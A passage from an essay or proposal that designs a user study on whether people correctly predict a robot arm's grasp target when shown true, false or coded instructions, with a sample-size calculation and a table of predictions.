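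There is also no standard measure of how well people understand an agent's goal. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) reviewed earlier user studies and found no comprehensive way to assess people's understanding of a reward function. Some of those studies asked only whether an explanation seemed helpful. The preference for English in Siu and colleagues' experiment shows that this is a poor substitute for testing understanding.

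The experiment would take fairly little work, because researchers who run swap tests already have the recordings. It would need clips from two policies, one that has passed swap tests and one that repeats each scene's usual task, in scenes with several objects within reach. Each clip would stop before the gripper closes. Experimenters would show the same clip to different people. Some would see it with the instruction the robot received, others with a false instruction that names another object in the scene, and others with no instruction.

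A fourth group could see only a code such as "Task 34", following McDermott's advice to use names like G0034. These people would know that the robot has a task, but not what it is. If the code raises confidence as much as the real instruction does, the increase comes from the belief that the robot has a goal, not from the instruction's words.

The experimenters would have to separate whether the robot was actually given an instruction from whether its behaviour matches that instruction. For example, the robot in a clip might have been told to take the plate, even though the usual object in that scene is the bowl.

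| Policy in the clip | What the arm heads for | Prediction from the true instruction ("plate") | Prediction from the false one ("bowl") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the words | The plate | Right | Wrong |
| Repeats the scene's usual task | The bowl | Wrong | Right |

With the second policy, people who read a false instruction would make better predictions than people who read the true one. An experiment that used only policies like the first would show that true instructions help, but it would miss the cases where readers most need a warning.

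The questions could follow those in *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), a study of how robots signal where they are going. Its participants watched ten short clips of a moving robot, chose from a list what it would do next, and rated their confidence and their trust in the robot from 1 to 7. A percentage scale for confidence would be better here, because the experimenters could subtract accuracy from it directly. Participants should also see a photograph of the same scene with the objects rearranged and predict what the same robot would do there. This second prediction is needed to test legibility, because participants can often make the first by following the line of the arm.

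A modest number of participants would do. Suppose people are right 50 per cent of the time without an instruction, and the experimenters want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 60 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Each condition then needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{0.1^2} \approx 384$$

independent predictions. Predictions by the same person tend to resemble each other, so more are necessary in practice. If 100 people each made ten predictions per condition, that would be enough as long as the correlation between one person's predictions stayed below about 0.18. The experimenters would also need dozens of different clips, since a result from three or four might depend on those particular movements.

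Stopping the clips at different moments would show whether people use what they see to correct what they have read. Before the arm moves, they can use only the instruction and the scene. When the gripper is a few centimetres above the bowl, the movement makes the target almost obvious, and anyone who read "plate" and still predicts the plate is trusting the instruction over what they see. Participants could also watch complete clips in which the gripper closes on nothing, and say what the robot was trying to pick up. If people who read "plate" say the plate and people who read "bowl" say the bowl after watching the same clip, their explanation comes from the instruction rather than the robot's behaviour.
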